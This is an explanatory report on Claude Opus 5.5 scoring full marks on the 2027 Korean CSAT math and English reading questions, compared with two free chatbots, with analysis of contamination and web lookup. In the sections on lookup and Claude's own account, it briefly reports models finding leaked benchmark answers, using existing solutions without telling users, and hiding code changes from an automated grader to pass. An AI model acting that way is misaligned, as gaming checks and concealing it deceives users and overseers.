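# Claude Opus 5.5 and the 2027 Korean college entrance exam: full marks in English reading and math

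## What is the exam, and what is the model that took it?

Claude Opus 5.5 is an AI model made by the American company Anthropic. It correctly answered all 74 English reading and math questions that a reporter gave it from South Korea's 2027 college entrance exam, according to The Korea Times' *It takes only minutes for AI tool to ace all English, math* (2026). According to the model's own output, it took less than five minutes. Students took the exam on 19 November 2026, the day before the article appeared.

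The exam is the College Scholastic Ability Test (CSAT), which Koreans call the Suneung. The Korea Institute for Curriculum and Evaluation (KICE), a state body, writes it, runs it once a year and publishes the answer keys. It has six sections: Korean, mathematics, English, Korean history, an "inquiry" section with up to two subjects from the sciences, social studies or vocational fields, and a second foreign language or Classical Chinese. Only Korean history is compulsory, and a candidate who skips it receives no scores for any section. Claude took 74 questions, from math and the non-listening part of English, so "full marks" here covers less of the exam than the perfect CSAT scores that Korean newspapers report.

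### What the exam decides, and for whom

South Korean universities fill their places in two rounds. The early round is based mostly on school records and the regular round mostly on the CSAT. The Asia Business Daily's *2027 University Admissions Announced* reports 345,717 places for 2027, with 80.3 percent in the early round and 19.7 percent in the regular round. The Korean Council for University Education (KCUE) counts 63,195 places, 18.3 percent of the total, that universities award mainly on CSAT scores. Such places make up 92.7 percent of the regular round (KCUE, 2025).

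The exam affects more admissions than the figure of less than a fifth of places suggests. Some early-round places also require a minimum CSAT grade, so a student whose school record had nearly secured an offer can lose it by doing badly in November. The regular round is also larger in and around Seoul than in the rest of the country.

The 2027 exam had about 540,000 candidates, according to *국어 쉬워져 수학이 정시 당락 가른다… 정시 무게중심 이동* (이 and 김, 2026). That number probably counts registrations, so fewer people will have sat the papers. A year earlier, 554,174 people registered and 493,896 turned up. Of those who turned up, 333,102 were still at school and 160,794, about one in three, were not, according to official figures in *‘영어 쇼크’ 1등급 3.11%로 반토막 “수능 역사상 가장 어려웠다”* (이). Most of the second group were graduates trying again. Admissions companies expected even more repeaters in 2026, partly because the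 next exam drops the elective subjects in Korean and math and candidates wanted to avoid retraining for a new format.

KICE names each exam after the academic year in which successful candidates enter college, so the "2027 CSAT" took place in November 2026 and the "2026 CSAT" on 13 November 2025. Some English-language reports use the calendar year instead. For example, the Straits Times' *Why Suneung's perfect scorers are keeping quiet this year* (2026) calls the November 2026 exam the 2026 Suneung. This report uses the official name throughout.

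### How KICE writes the questions

KICE recruits university professors and schoolteachers and divides them into a group that writes the questions and a group that reviews them. About 40 days before the exam, both groups move into a closed facility with no outside contact and no electronic devices. This account comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models on the 2026 Korean CSAT Mathematics Exam* (Pyeon, Heo and colleagues, 2025), in which a group at Chungnam National University ran AI models on the previous year's math section. The group chose the CSAT because nobody outside the system sees the questions until the exam is over.

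KICE ties about half of the questions in each subject to the textbooks and lectures of EBS, the public educational broadcaster. 경향신문's *올 수능일 11월19일…평가원 '영어 1등급 비율 6% 안팎' 시사* explains that the link is indirect, since the writers rework a concept, chart or passage from the EBS material into a new question and do not reprint EBS questions. Reviewers also check for accidental resemblance to commercial mock exams and discard questions that are too similar. Although the questions are secret, a well-prepared candidate should therefore recognise a good deal of the material, but will still have to solve every question afresh.

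### The two papers

Candidates have 100 minutes, from 10:30 a.m. to 12:10 p.m., to answer 30 math questions. This averages three minutes and twenty seconds per question, though the easy ones take far less and the last few can take 15 minutes each. Everyone answers questions 1 to 22, which cover Math I (exponential and logarithmic functions, trigonometric functions, sequences) and Math II (limits, differentiation, integration). Questions 23 to 30 cover one of three fields, which each candidate chooses in advance: probability and statistics, calculus, or geometry.

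Every question is worth 2, 3 or 4 points. Of the 30 questions, 21 are multiple choice with five options, and the other nine require the candidate to write a whole number from 0 to 999. A blind guess on one of those nine succeeds one time in a thousand, compared with one time in five on a multiple-choice question.

The 22 common questions carry 74 points and the eight elective questions 26, which gives each candidate a paper out of 100. The printed booklet, however, contains all three electives, and candidates have to find their own part in it. Anyone who hands the whole booklet to an AI model hands it more than any student answers:

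- questions: 22 + 3 × 8 = 46
- points: 74 + 3 × 26 = 152

Pyeon and colleagues scored their models on these 46 questions, and the newspaper gave Claude the same set. No student can earn 152 points. Claude's result is equivalent to a student scoring 100 on each of three papers that share their first 22 questions.

English follows after lunch, from 13:10 to 14:20, and has 45 questions, each with five options. KICE (한국교육과정평가원) gives the details in *2027학년도 대학수학능력시험 6월 모의평가 실시* (2026), its press release announcing the June mock exam, and says there that the mock and the real exam have the same number of questions. The first 17 are listening questions, played in a broadcast of up to 25 minutes. That leaves at least 45 minutes for the 28 reading questions, or a little over a minute and a half for each passage and its question.

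Reading is apparently worth 63 of the 100 points on the 2027 English paper, with 37 for listening, which is the usual split. KICE's release gives only the total. Each of the 45 questions is worth 2 or 3 points, so ten must be worth 3 for the total to reach 100. The 28 reading questions are therefore worth between 56 and 66 points.

Claude's test had 74 questions, 46 in math and 28 in English. Sixty-one were multiple choice with five options and 13 required a numerical answer, so random guessing would have produced about 12 correct answers. A human candidate answers only 58 of the 74, because each candidate takes one of the three math electives, and has at least 145 minutes to do so.

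### How hard the 2027 papers were

KICE reports results in nine grades, of which Level 1 is the best. In English, every candidate who scores at least 90 out of 100 gets Level 1, while in math Level 1 goes to roughly the top 4 percent of candidates. For math, KICE also reports a percentile and a standard score, which expresses how far a candidate's raw score is from the average.

The score reports leave out raw points, so the raw score needed for Level 1 in math can only be estimated. On the evening of the exam, the Seoul daily 세계일보 (Segye Ilbo) collected estimates from EBSi, EBS's exam website, and from the private tutoring companies Megastudy and Jongno.

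| Elective | EBSi | Megastudy | Jongno | 2026 exam, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability and statistics | 90 | 88–89 | 89 | 87 |
| Calculus | 86 | 84–86 | 86 | 85 |
| Geometry | 89 | 86–88 | 87 | 85 |

On any of these estimates, a student in the calculus group could miss three four-point questions, score 88 and still get the top grade. A fourth miss would lower the score to 84, which is at or below the cutoff, depending on the estimate. The top 4 percent of scorers in the country therefore include many students who missed two or three questions.

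The thresholds rose from the year before by up to four points in geometry, by one to three in probability and statistics, and hardly at all in calculus. Jongno expected the highest standard scores to stay at 137 for probability and statistics and 139 for calculus and geometry. Top standard scores are higher when an exam is harder, so this suggests that the math paper was about as hard as the previous year's. The estimates are based on scores that candidates calculated themselves within hours, and a stronger group of repeaters would raise the thresholds even if the questions were no easier.

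Teachers largely agreed on which questions separated the candidates: 21 and 22 in the common part, and 28 and 30 in the electives. According to another report in 세계일보, the hardest of all was question 21, from Math II. It defines a second function in terms of a cubic, and candidates must study where the second function is differentiable and infer the cubic from that. In question 30 in calculus, they must find a piecewise function that satisfies given conditions on a definite integral, then evaluate another integral by substitution. In question 30 in geometry, they must locate points and figures in three-dimensional space and compute the area of a projection. Questions 21, 22 and 30 all require a numerical answer, with no options to test against. Nam Chi-yeol, a schoolteacher who leads the EBS math team, said that question 21 and the elective questions 28 and 30 had secured "a certain degree"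 of separation among strong students.

English has had more trouble than math in recent years. In the 2026 exam, only 3.11 percent of candidates (15,154 people) reached Level 1, the lowest share since the fixed threshold was introduced with the 2018 exam. The share was 6.22 percent in the 2025 exam and 12.66 percent in the 2021 exam. The government had introduced the fixed threshold to take pressure off English, but in 2026 the top grade was rarer in English than in math, where 4.62 percent got it. According to 세계일보, Oh Seung-geol, then head of KICE, said the writers had replaced many questions because they looked too much like commercial mock exams, and had not checked closely enough how hard the replacements were. Oh resigned over the failure. Kim Moon-hee, who now runs KICE, hinted at a Level 1 share of around 6 percent for 2027 and increased the share of schoolteachers on the writing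 team to about half, starting with the June mock exam.

First assessments suggest that KICE at least changed the difficulty of the English paper in the right direction. They rate the 2027 paper as easier than the notorious 2026 one but harder than the September 2026 mock exam. The math paper Claude took was about as hard as usual.

Students with a perfect score in every subject they take are very rare. The Straits Times counts 69 in the past decade. Five came from the 2026 exam, about one in 100,000 of those who sat it, and four of the five were in their last year of school while the other was a repeater. For 2027, the count in late November was at least three, based on candidates who had marked their own papers, and The Korea Times' *CSAT perfect scorers shun spotlight amid AI cheating suspicions* (2026) expected it to grow. None of the three wants to be named, for fear of being accused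 of cheating with AI. These students are a poor comparison for Claude's 74 out of 74, because they also had to get through Korean, history and their inquiry subjects without a mistake. Many otherwise perfect students lose marks on the Korean paper, which has long passages on law and philosophy. The number with full marks in both math and English reading must be much larger.

All student figures for 2027 are provisional. KICE takes objections to questions and answers after each exam. It had scheduled the final answer key for 1 December and the score reports for 11 December 2026, according to 김 in *2027학년도 수능 11월 19일 시행…가채점표 작성 가능*.

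### Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, two months before the exam. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes it as the first model in a new 5.5 family, about equal to Claude Fable 5.1 on most work and 40 percent cheaper to run than its predecessor, Opus 5. Opus is the second of Anthropic's model tiers, below Fable and above the smaller Sonnet and Haiku. Anyone with a paid Claude plan can use Opus 5.5.

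Claude is a large language model, a program that has learned from enormous amounts of text to continue a text sensibly. It reads and writes in tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a word or part of a word. It produces them one at a time, each depending on everything before it. Three other abilities matter for an exam. The model accepts pictures as well as text, and Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5.5* advertises it for dense documents, charts and diagrams, which a math booklet is full of. It can take in up to a million tokens at once, so two exam papers fit easily. It can also use tools by writing a short program, which software around the model runs, and then reading the output as text. In the newspaper's test, Claude said it had done this for two questions in probability and statistics.

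A model of this kind differs from the chatbots of a few years ago mainly in its use of reasoning tokens, which it writes for itself while it works on a problem, before it begins its answer. They do roughly what scratch paper does for a student. For example, a model that must answer 47 × 86 at once has to produce the digits of the result without writing any steps, while a model with room to reason can first write that 47 × 80 is 3,760 and 47 × 6 is 282, then add the two to get 4,042. Each intermediate line becomes part of the text on which the next token depends. The model can also try a substitution in an integral, notice that it doesn't help, and start again.

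Anthropic calls this "thinking" and bills reasoning tokens like any other output, at $20 per million tokens for Opus 5.5, so 100,000 tokens of reasoning and answers cost $2. Users see at most a summary of the reasoning, though reasoning can make up most of the output. In a sample reply in Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, 312 of 348 output tokens are reasoning.

How much the model reasons depends partly on the effort setting, which has five levels: low, medium, high, extra high and max. In the Claude app, the setting is in a menu next to the send button. According to Anthropic's *Effort*, it affects everything the model writes, including its tool use, and works as a signal rather than a fixed token budget. At a low setting, the model still reasons about hard problems, but less than it would at a higher one.

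According to Anthropic's documentation, nobody can switch off Opus 5.5's thinking mode, but the mode is adaptive. For each request, the model determines whether to reason and for how long, and it may answer a simple question directly. Anthropic gives a multistep math problem as an example of a request that triggers deeper reasoning. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports, less precisely, that the model always uses a reasoning process.

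The Korea Times ran its test on "High". That is the default for most Claude models, but Opus 5.5 defaults to medium, one level lower. There are two levels above High, including max, which Anthropic used for most of the benchmark scores it publishes for the model.

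## What did the Korea Times test do, and what did it find?

A reporter at The Korea Times uploaded the 2027 English and math papers as PDF files to three AI systems and compared their answers with KICE's published answer key. One was Claude Opus 5.5, on a paid plan with the effort setting on High. The others were the free versions of Perplexity, an AI search service, and ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. The newspaper does not name the models used by the two free services.

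The reporter gave Claude a two-sentence prompt. The first sentence announced the math and English questions, and the second was "Solve them and tell me the answers." The reporter included no worked examples, advice on method, or instructions for questions Claude couldn't solve. Claude answered every question, and every answer matched the key.

| System | English reading (of 28) | Math (of 46) | Total (of 74) | Wrong | Blank or unconfirmed |
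|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (paid, High) | 28 | 46 | 74 | 0 | 0 |
| Perplexity (free) | 27 | 44 | 71 | 1 | 2 |
| ChatGPT (free) | 28 | 32 | 60 | 2 | 12 |

Together, the systems attempted 83 reading questions and answered all of them correctly. Almost all of the difference between their results comes from math, where ChatGPT fell 14 short.

All three of Perplexity's misses involved a figure. It left blank an English question that required reading a chart and a math question that required reading the graph of a function. It said it could not reliably recover the visual information from the PDFs. Its one wrong answer was to geometry question 27, on the area of a triangle inside a regular hexagonal prism, where it chose option 3 instead of option 1. In a later reply, Perplexity said it had submitted that answer without completing a reliable calculation, and it could not establish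 whether it had misread the diagram. The newspaper doesn't list the 14 math questions that ChatGPT missed or explain why 12 of them stayed unconfirmed.

### KICE's final key

The article appeared the day after the exam, so the reporter must have marked the answers against KICE's provisional key. Candidates could object to questions and answers until 6 p.m. on 23 November. According to 장 (2026), in *수능 이의신청 76개 문항 '문제·정답 이상 없음'*, KICE received 189 objections. After it removed duplicates, withdrawals and comments unrelated to the questions, 154 objections to 76 questions remained. A working committee that included outside experts reviewed these, and a second committee made the final decision. On 1 December, KICE announced that it had found nothing wrong with any of the 76 questions.

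The provisional answer key became final without any changes (송, 2026, *2027학년도 수능 이의신청 189건…154건 심사, 76개 문항 모두 '정답'*), so the scores in the table stand.

There was little dispute about these two subjects. *수능 이의신청 189건…‘진시황 논란’ 세계사 2번에 23건 집중* (이, 2026) reports five objections in math and 56 in English, down from 467 in English the year before. One person seems to have written 26 of the 56. Question 33, on a passage about perception and imagination, drew the most complaints in English, with ten. In the September mock exam, question 33 was a fill-in-the-blank item and one of those that analysts expected to separate the stronger students, according to *9월 모평 ‘불영어’ 오명 벗어났다…국어·수학 다소 어려워* (김, 2026). All three AI systems gave the official answer to question 33 on the actual exam.

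### Blank answers and wrong answers

A system can fail on a question by giving a wrong answer or by abstaining, which means leaving the question blank or marking the answer as unconfirmed. A single score combines these two kinds of failure, so they are easier to tell apart with separate figures for coverage (the share of questions the system answers) and accuracy on those questions.

Perplexity answered 72 of the 74 questions, or 97 percent, and got 71 of those 72 right. ChatGPT answered only 34 of the 46 math questions, or 74 percent, and got 32 of those 34 right. Its math score of 32 out of 46 was low mainly because it didn't answer 12 questions. It answered only two incorrectly.

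KICE does not deduct points for wrong answers, so a blank and a mistake both score zero and a sensible candidate guesses. Random guesses on ChatGPT's 12 unconfirmed questions would have added 2.4 correct answers on average if all 12 were multiple choice, and practically none if all of them required a number. Its score therefore depends slightly on whether it guesses, which has little to do with mathematics. The quoted prompt did not include an instruction to guess, so it would be unfair to treat the blanks as bad exam technique.

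A student using ChatGPT to check homework would have received 34 answers, two of them wrong, and a list of 12 questions to work on elsewhere. If ChatGPT had guessed at random on those 12, the student would have received about ten more wrong answers, with no way to tell them from the right ones. A test that reports only the total score would still reward the guessing, because about two of the guesses would be right.

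Accuracy on attempted questions can also mislead, since a system could reach 100 percent by answering only the easy two-point questions. ChatGPT presumably skipped questions it found hard. If so, its 94 percent in math comes from an easier set of questions than Perplexity's 98 percent (44 of 45), and the real gap between the two is wider than the difference between those percentages. But the samples are small, and two errors in 34 answers are compatible with a long-run accuracy from about 80 to 99 percent.

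Abstention is also useful only if it happens on the questions a model can't answer reliably. Perplexity abstained on two questions whose figures it couldn't read, but it submitted an answer to the hexagonal prism question that, by its own later account, wasn't based on a reliable calculation. Someone reading its answers had no reason to trust that one less than the other 71.

The Korea Times does not report whether ChatGPT offered a tentative answer to any of the 12 questions where its answer was unconfirmed. If it did and some were right, a more generous marker would have given it more than 32.

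### Claude's result in exam marks

In math, Claude scored 100 with each of the three electives, 10 to 16 points above the Level 1 cutoffs estimated on exam night. A student with 100 would also get the highest standard score available in that elective.

Free Perplexity would have reached Level 1 in math too. No question is worth more than 4 points, so with one wrong answer and one blank, it lost at most 8 points on the geometry paper and at most 4 on each of the others. It therefore scored at least 92 in geometry and 96 on the other two papers, above every published estimate of the cutoff. Converting ChatGPT's result in this way would require knowing which questions it missed, because an error in the common section counts on all three papers, while an error in an elective counts on only one.

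The English result is harder to convert to a grade because the reporter left out the listening section. Claude got full marks in reading, which is probably worth 63 points, so it would need 27 of the 37 listening points to reach the 90 required for Level 1. Whatever the exact split between reading and listening, a candidate with full marks in reading can lose ten points in listening and still get Level 1. On the usual split, three of the 17 listening questions are worth 3 points and the other 14 are worth 2, so such a candidate could miss any three questions, or as many as five if each was worth 2.

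That is a modest requirement for anyone who understands spoken English, but the test does not show whether Claude could meet it. With no listening points, 63 points would mean Level 4, since English grades drop one level every ten points. Level 1 is not especially rare this year. 이데일리's *영어 1등급 예상 비율 7~10%…국어 1등급은 90점 이상* (2026) gives the expected share of candidates as 7 to 10 percent.

A student who took only the sections Claude took would not receive any of these marks, because the Korean history section is compulsory. The missing Korean paper is a more serious gap in the evidence, since many strong students lose marks on it. Claude also did not take science or social studies. The Korea Times' *GPT-6 Astra aces Korean college entrance exam* (2026) describes a broader test on the previous year's exam, with Korean, history and science papers and no internet access.

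### Where "less than five minutes" comes from

After returning its answers, Claude estimated that the task had taken less than five minutes, and The Korea Times reported this as an estimate. The newspaper gives no start and finish times and says its timings for all three systems are approximate.

A language model has no built-in sense of how much time has passed. Unless the software around it supplies timestamps or it runs a program that reads a clock, it generates a figure such as "less than five minutes" as it does the rest of its text, based on what is plausible in context. The article doesn't mention any timestamps, so Claude's figure is an estimate rather than a measurement, though it may well be right.

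VietNamNet, a Vietnamese news site, soon retold the story without the qualification, reporting as fact that the model had reached 100 percent accuracy in under five minutes.

Five minutes for 74 questions would be about four seconds per question, including the time to convert the pages into images and run Python on two of the problems. A student has 145 minutes for 58 questions, or around 150 seconds each. The free systems were apparently faster than Claude. Perplexity took at most an estimated 20 seconds for English and 1 minute 50 seconds for math, and ChatGPT took about 10 seconds for its 28 English answers. The newspaper gives no time for ChatGPT's math.

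The broad conclusion would hold even if the estimate were far off. If Claude had taken ten times as long, it would still have finished in under 50 minutes, about a third of the time students have for fewer questions. The published times are of little use for comparing systems, where the exact figure matters more.

### What one perfect run supports

Claude sat the test once. Language models generally choose each token partly at random, so a second run on the same papers could produce different reasoning and a different answer. One perfect score may not show how Claude would usually do.

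If Claude has the same chance *p* of answering each question correctly, independently of the others, its chance of getting all 74 right is *p*^74.

| Accuracy per question | Chance of 74 out of 74 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.04% |
| 95% | 2.2% |
| 96% | 4.9% |
| 98% | 22% |
| 99% | 48% |
| 99.9% | 93% |

A model that answers 90 percent of questions correctly would almost never get a perfect score, as Claude did. At 98 percent accuracy, it would get one in more than a fifth of runs, and at 99 percent, in slightly under half. Claude's single run is therefore strong evidence against accuracy as low as 90 percent, but it can't distinguish 98 percent from 99.9 percent.

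Statisticians summarise this with a lower bound, the accuracy *p* at which a perfect score on all 74 questions would occur 5 percent of the time. Solving *p*^74 = 0.05 gives about 0.96, so the one-sided 95 percent lower bound is 96 percent. At any lower accuracy, a perfect score would occur less than 5 percent of the time. The bound is 94 percent for the 46 math questions alone and 90 percent for the 28 reading questions.

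An accuracy of 96 percent means three misses in 74 questions, the same number Perplexity had. On this calculation, the test can't quite rule out that Claude's typical score is no better than Perplexity's score that day.

The calculation ignores differences in difficulty between questions. The 96 percent bound still holds for average accuracy and is if anything cautious, because a perfect score becomes less likely when a model's chances vary from question to question around the same average. But an average over 74 questions mostly reflects the routine ones. Teachers singled out only eight questions as decisive, two in the common section and two in each elective. Claude got all eight right, but the same formula with 8 in place of 74 gives a lower bound of only 69 percent for accuracy on these questions. A model that never missed an ordinary question and had an 80 percent chance of solving each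 of these eight would still get full marks in about 17 percent of runs.

The assumption that the answers are independent is more doubtful, because one fault can spoil many answers at once. In an extreme case, a model might read the PDF files properly in nine runs out of ten and solve everything, then misread them in the tenth and get everything wrong. Its average accuracy would be 90 percent, well below the bound, yet it would get a perfect score in 90 percent of its runs. This kind of fault is a real concern because, by Claude's own account, the formulas came through as garbled text and it recovered by working from images of the pages. One run can't show how reliably it would recover this way.

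Without the independence assumption, the whole run counts as a single trial with a single success. The 95 percent lower bound on Claude's chance of a perfect score is then 5 percent, which is hardly informative. Ten perfect runs in a row would raise that bound to 74 percent. If each run really takes about five minutes, the reporter could have done ten in an afternoon, which would have been more valuable than adding another system to the comparison.

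Newspapers are also more likely to print a story about a perfect score than about 73 out of 74, so readers tend to hear about the runs that went well. There is no sign that the reporter tried several times and picked the best run, and the article includes two imperfect results.

### How far the three systems can be compared

The Korea Times cautions that this was not a controlled ranking, since settings differed and the reporter did not standardise tool use. Claude ran on a paid plan with effort set to High, while the other two were free services, and companies usually give free users less computing power or a weaker model. A fair comparison of the underlying models would give each the same page images, the same tools and a similar allowance for reasoning, and would repeat each run.

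The gap between Claude and Perplexity could be luck. Their outcomes differed on only three questions, and Claude did better on all three. If the systems were equally good, each of those questions would be like a coin toss, and three tosses all land the same way one time in four. Claude and ChatGPT had different outcomes on 14 questions, and Claude did better on all of them. For equally good systems, a result that one-sided would happen about once in 8,000 tests, so chance is not a reasonable explanation.

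The result is useful to someone choosing between free ChatGPT and a paid Claude plan for math homework, at least as a record of what the two products did with these files in November 2026. It is weak evidence about which company has the better model. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released earlier in the autumn, had already scored full marks in math in the broader test that The Korea Times covered in September, so the free version's 32 out of 46 is not the limit of what OpenAI's models can do.

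Web access was also uncontrolled. KICE had posted its provisional answers online on the day of the exam, and the article does not mention whether the reporter turned off web search for any of the three systems.

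## Could the answers have come from memory or from the web?

The answers were already online, so Claude could in principle have scored full marks by finding the key and copying it. It could also have learned the exam questions in training, or questions so similar that little was left to solve. Researchers call it contamination when a model's training data contains test questions, answers or near copies of them.

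### The exact questions

Contamination has made older math tests less reliable. Pyeon and colleagues cite a 2024 study that reported it across 31 models for popular problem collections such as GSM8K and MATH, and a 2025 study in which scores dropped substantially on competition problems that had been unavailable during training.

The dates all but rule out the possibility that Claude had memorized answers to the 2027 CSAT. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, 58 days before the exam. KICE's question writers go into isolation about 40 days before the exam, which in 2026 was around 10 October. Most of the questions probably did not exist when Anthropic finished the model, so even a leak from the closed facility would have come too late to be in its training data.

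The training cutoff also suggests that the answers did not come from memory. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists June 2026 for Opus 5.5, apparently as the reliable knowledge cutoff, the date up to which a model's knowledge is most complete. Training data can run later, as it did for Claude Opus 4.5, which has a reliable knowledge cutoff of May 2025 and training data up to August 2025, according to Anthropic. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5* gives May 2026 for both dates. If the gap for Opus 5.5 were three months, as it was for Opus 4.5, its training data would end in September 2026, two months before the exam.

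The release date is better evidence than the training cutoff because anyone can check it, while the cutoff depends on the company's own records. Anthropic could still have put a newer model behind the same name, but this would matter only if it had trained that model on the exam papers between the afternoon of 19 November and the reporter's test, at most a day later.

GPT-6 Astra's full marks in September lack this protection, because the exam it took had been public for ten months. But other evidence suggests that models don't need to have seen the questions to score well. Pyeon and colleagues typed in the 2026 math questions within two hours of their release and still saw perfect scores. *KCSAT-ML* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026) found no drop in GPT-5's accuracy on an exam held after the model's training cutoff.

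### Similar questions

Claude has almost certainly trained on questions that resemble those in the exam. The format of the math section hardly changes. According to Pyeon and colleagues, each question number kept the same type and point value from 2022 to 2026, so they could fill in those parts of their dataset before they saw the exam. Question 30, for example, is always a four-point question with a numerical answer.

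Past papers are easy to find too. Park and colleagues collected 664 math problems from the 2014 to 2025 exams, using booklets KICE had made public. EBS books, which about half of the exam draws on indirectly, and commercial mock exams contain many more problems. Anthropic (2026) describes the training data for Opus 5.5 only in broad terms, as a mix of public online material, public and private datasets, user data and synthetic data. The description doesn't mention Korean exam material, but it would be surprising if the training data left out more than a decade of openly posted papers.

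The 2026 English paper shows how easily exam writers produce near copies of existing questions. KICE replaced many of the paper's questions because they resembled mock exams. According to 세계일보, reviewers noticed the resemblance after the writers had finished, so people with no outside contact had still written a good number of questions close to ones already on sale. The review presumably left fewer near copies in the final paper, but reviewers can only remove the ones they recognise.

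Pyeon and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that entering the questions quickly also keeps *similar* problems out of the training data. Quick entry keeps out that year's questions, but the training data could still include similar problems from earlier papers and practice books, which were available long before.

Whether this kind of exposure should count against a model depends on what the model learned from it. Suppose a practice book asks for the area between the curve *y* = *x*² and the line *y* = 2*x*, which is 4/3, and the exam asks the same about *y* = *x*² and *y* = 3*x*, where the area is 9/2. A model that memorized the answer 4/3 would get the exam question wrong. A model that learned some calculus from the book, much as a student does, would get both right by integrating the difference between the line *y* = *kx* and the curve from 0 to *k*, which gives *k*³/6.

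A reasonable test is therefore whether the model still succeeds after someone changes the details that determine the answer. GSM-Plus, which Pyeon and colleagues mention, rewords grade-school problems and alters their numbers for this purpose. The 13 CSAT questions that require a whole number from 0 to 999 offer some protection against recall, since a remembered answer to a similar question would rarely be right.

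Memory could have helped more in English reading. Some questions ask for a missing phrase or for the original order of a passage's paragraphs. If KICE adapted such a passage from a book in Claude's training data, Claude might recall the original wording and answer with little attention to the argument. KICE's editing would make this harder, but The Korea Times did not check whether Claude had recalled any passages, so memory may have contributed to the full marks in reading.

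Developers also train on public test questions on purpose, which is harmless if they measure the result on other questions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5, the company's report on that model's abilities and safety, corrects a statement about ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples. Anthropic had said that it trained the model only on the public training puzzles, but it had also used the public test puzzles. It replaced a chart of scores on the public test set with scores on a semi-private set that the model had not trained on. The model's training was the same in both cases, but only the second chart showed how well it carried over to new puzzles. The error also shows that a developer can be mistaken about what its own model has trained on.

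By that standard, Claude's CSAT result is closer to the corrected chart. Claude had probably trained on many old exams, and the reporter scored it on a new one. Students also prepare with old exams, often for years, so this doesn't make comparing them unfair. The result is good evidence that Claude can solve new questions of a very familiar kind, but weaker evidence about unfamiliar problems, because Claude may have trained on more past papers, mock exams and worked solutions than any student could get through.

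### The published key

If a model can search the web during the test, none of these dates matter, because a model whose training ended in June can still look up an exam from November. The Korea Times doesn't say whether Claude could search. Claude's speed doesn't settle the question, since five minutes is enough time to find an answer key.

Claude models have found leaked answers before. In a revision to the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reports that an improved check flagged 11 "unintended solutions" when several copies of the model worked together on BrowseComp, a test of whether AI systems can track down obscure facts online. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those problems, and the system still got eight of the 11 right. The overall score fell only from 86.81 to 86.57 percent. So even if Claude had looked up some CSAT answers, it might have been able to solve those questions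 anyway, though finding out would require a second run without the leak.

The other two systems provide a little indirect evidence against copying. Perplexity is a search service, yet it had trouble with figures, which would not have mattered if it had copied from the answer key. ChatGPT's 12 unconfirmed answers don't look like copying either. Apparently, being asked to solve the questions did not prompt either system to look for the key, even though it was public. Claude may behave differently, though.

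### Claude's own account

Claude's description of its work mentions no search. It reported that it worked from page images to get around garbled formulas and used Python to list every possibility in two questions. If it did, that is evidence against a lookup, because a model that had the answer key wouldn't need to do either. But this evidence comes from the same description, whose accuracy is in doubt.

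A model can report its tool use more reliably than its internal computation. When it runs a program or a search, the request and the result normally become part of the text it works from, so it can consult them when someone asks what it did. It has no comparable record of the computation inside the network that produced each token. Claude's statement about Python is therefore more trustworthy than a detailed account of how it "saw" the solution to a geometry problem would be. Claude could probably have reported a web search too, since that would also have left a record.

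Opus 5.5 might still have used an existing answer without saying so. Anthropic has tested for almost the same failure in programming tasks where a ready-made solution was within reach, for example in a newer version of the same software. It measured how often Claude models used the solution without telling the user. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5.5 did this slightly less often than Opus 5.5, so Opus 5.5 did it at least some of the time.

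Another of the company's tests is more reassuring. During some training exercises, Claude had concealed code changes from an automated grader in order to pass. Anthropic later gave records of these sessions to its models and asked them to summarise the work, without asking about the concealed changes. Sonnet 5.5 mentioned the changes 96.2 percent of the time, and Opus 5.5 did about as well.

Claude's silence about searching is weaker evidence that it didn't search if it often leaves searches unmentioned. Suppose a reader initially sees a 20 percent chance that Claude looked up the answers. If Claude would fail to mention a lookup 4 percent of the time, the rate in the test with the hidden changes, its silence lowers that chance to about 1 percent. If it would fail to mention a lookup half the time, the chance falls only to 11 percent. The true rate for a chat about exam questions is unknown.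 The newspaper also doesn't give the wording of its follow-up question, and the silence would be more informative if that question had asked directly about web searches.

Claude seems unlikely to have looked up the answers, mostly because the prompt asked it to solve the questions and the rest of its account describes solving them. Chat services also usually show when a search is running, so the reporter might have noticed one. This evidence is much weaker than the evidence from the release date, which doesn't depend on anything Claude wrote.

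### Controls

| Control | What it guards against | In the newspaper's test |
|---|---|---|
| Use only models released before the exam | Exact questions in the training data | Yes |
| Enter the questions as soon as KICE releases them | A model update that includes the exam; the spread of solutions online | Within about a day |
| Cut off all web access | Looking up the key | Unknown |
| Keep and publish a full log | An undisclosed lookup | No |
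| Change numbers or write new questions | Stored answers to similar questions; copied answers | No |

The rule about release dates limits how long an exam remains useful. No model released after November 2026 can take the 2027 CSAT under the same conditions, so each new generation has to be tested on the next exam.

To cut off the model's web access, a tester would have to block three routes. On Anthropic's developer platform, an administrator can disable web search, but web fetch, which retrieves a page from a known address, is a separate tool. A program the model writes could also download a page if the computer running it has an internet connection.

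A log should include every tool request and its result, with times. Readers could then have checked for searches themselves and seen a measured time instead of Claude's guess of "less than five minutes". Someone still has to examine the log closely. In the single-model version of the BrowseComp test, Anthropic's improved check found three unintended solutions that its original check had missed.

Changing the questions takes the most work, because someone has to solve each new version and confirm the answer. It is also the only control here that tests for stored answers to similar questions, and even a few changed questions would be informative. If the reporter had altered one number in each of ten math questions, a model that copied from the official key would have given the answers to the original questions. Switching off web access and saving the conversation would have been easier and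 removed most of the doubt about a lookup.

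## How does a model get from an exam PDF to an answer?

Claude told The Korea Times that its first difficulty was reading the exam, and that it solved this by turning the garbled PDF pages into images. A wrong answer can come from misreading the exam as easily as from bad mathematics, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which.

### Why formulas come out garbled

A PDF describes what a page looks like. For each character, it specifies a shape to draw, the font the shape comes from, and its position. A program that extracts text has to convert these shapes back into letters and digits, using a table in the file that links each shape to a character code. This usually works for ordinary Korean or English text. Fonts for formulas often lack this table or use private codes that other software can't interpret. The page still prints correctly because printing requires only the shapes.

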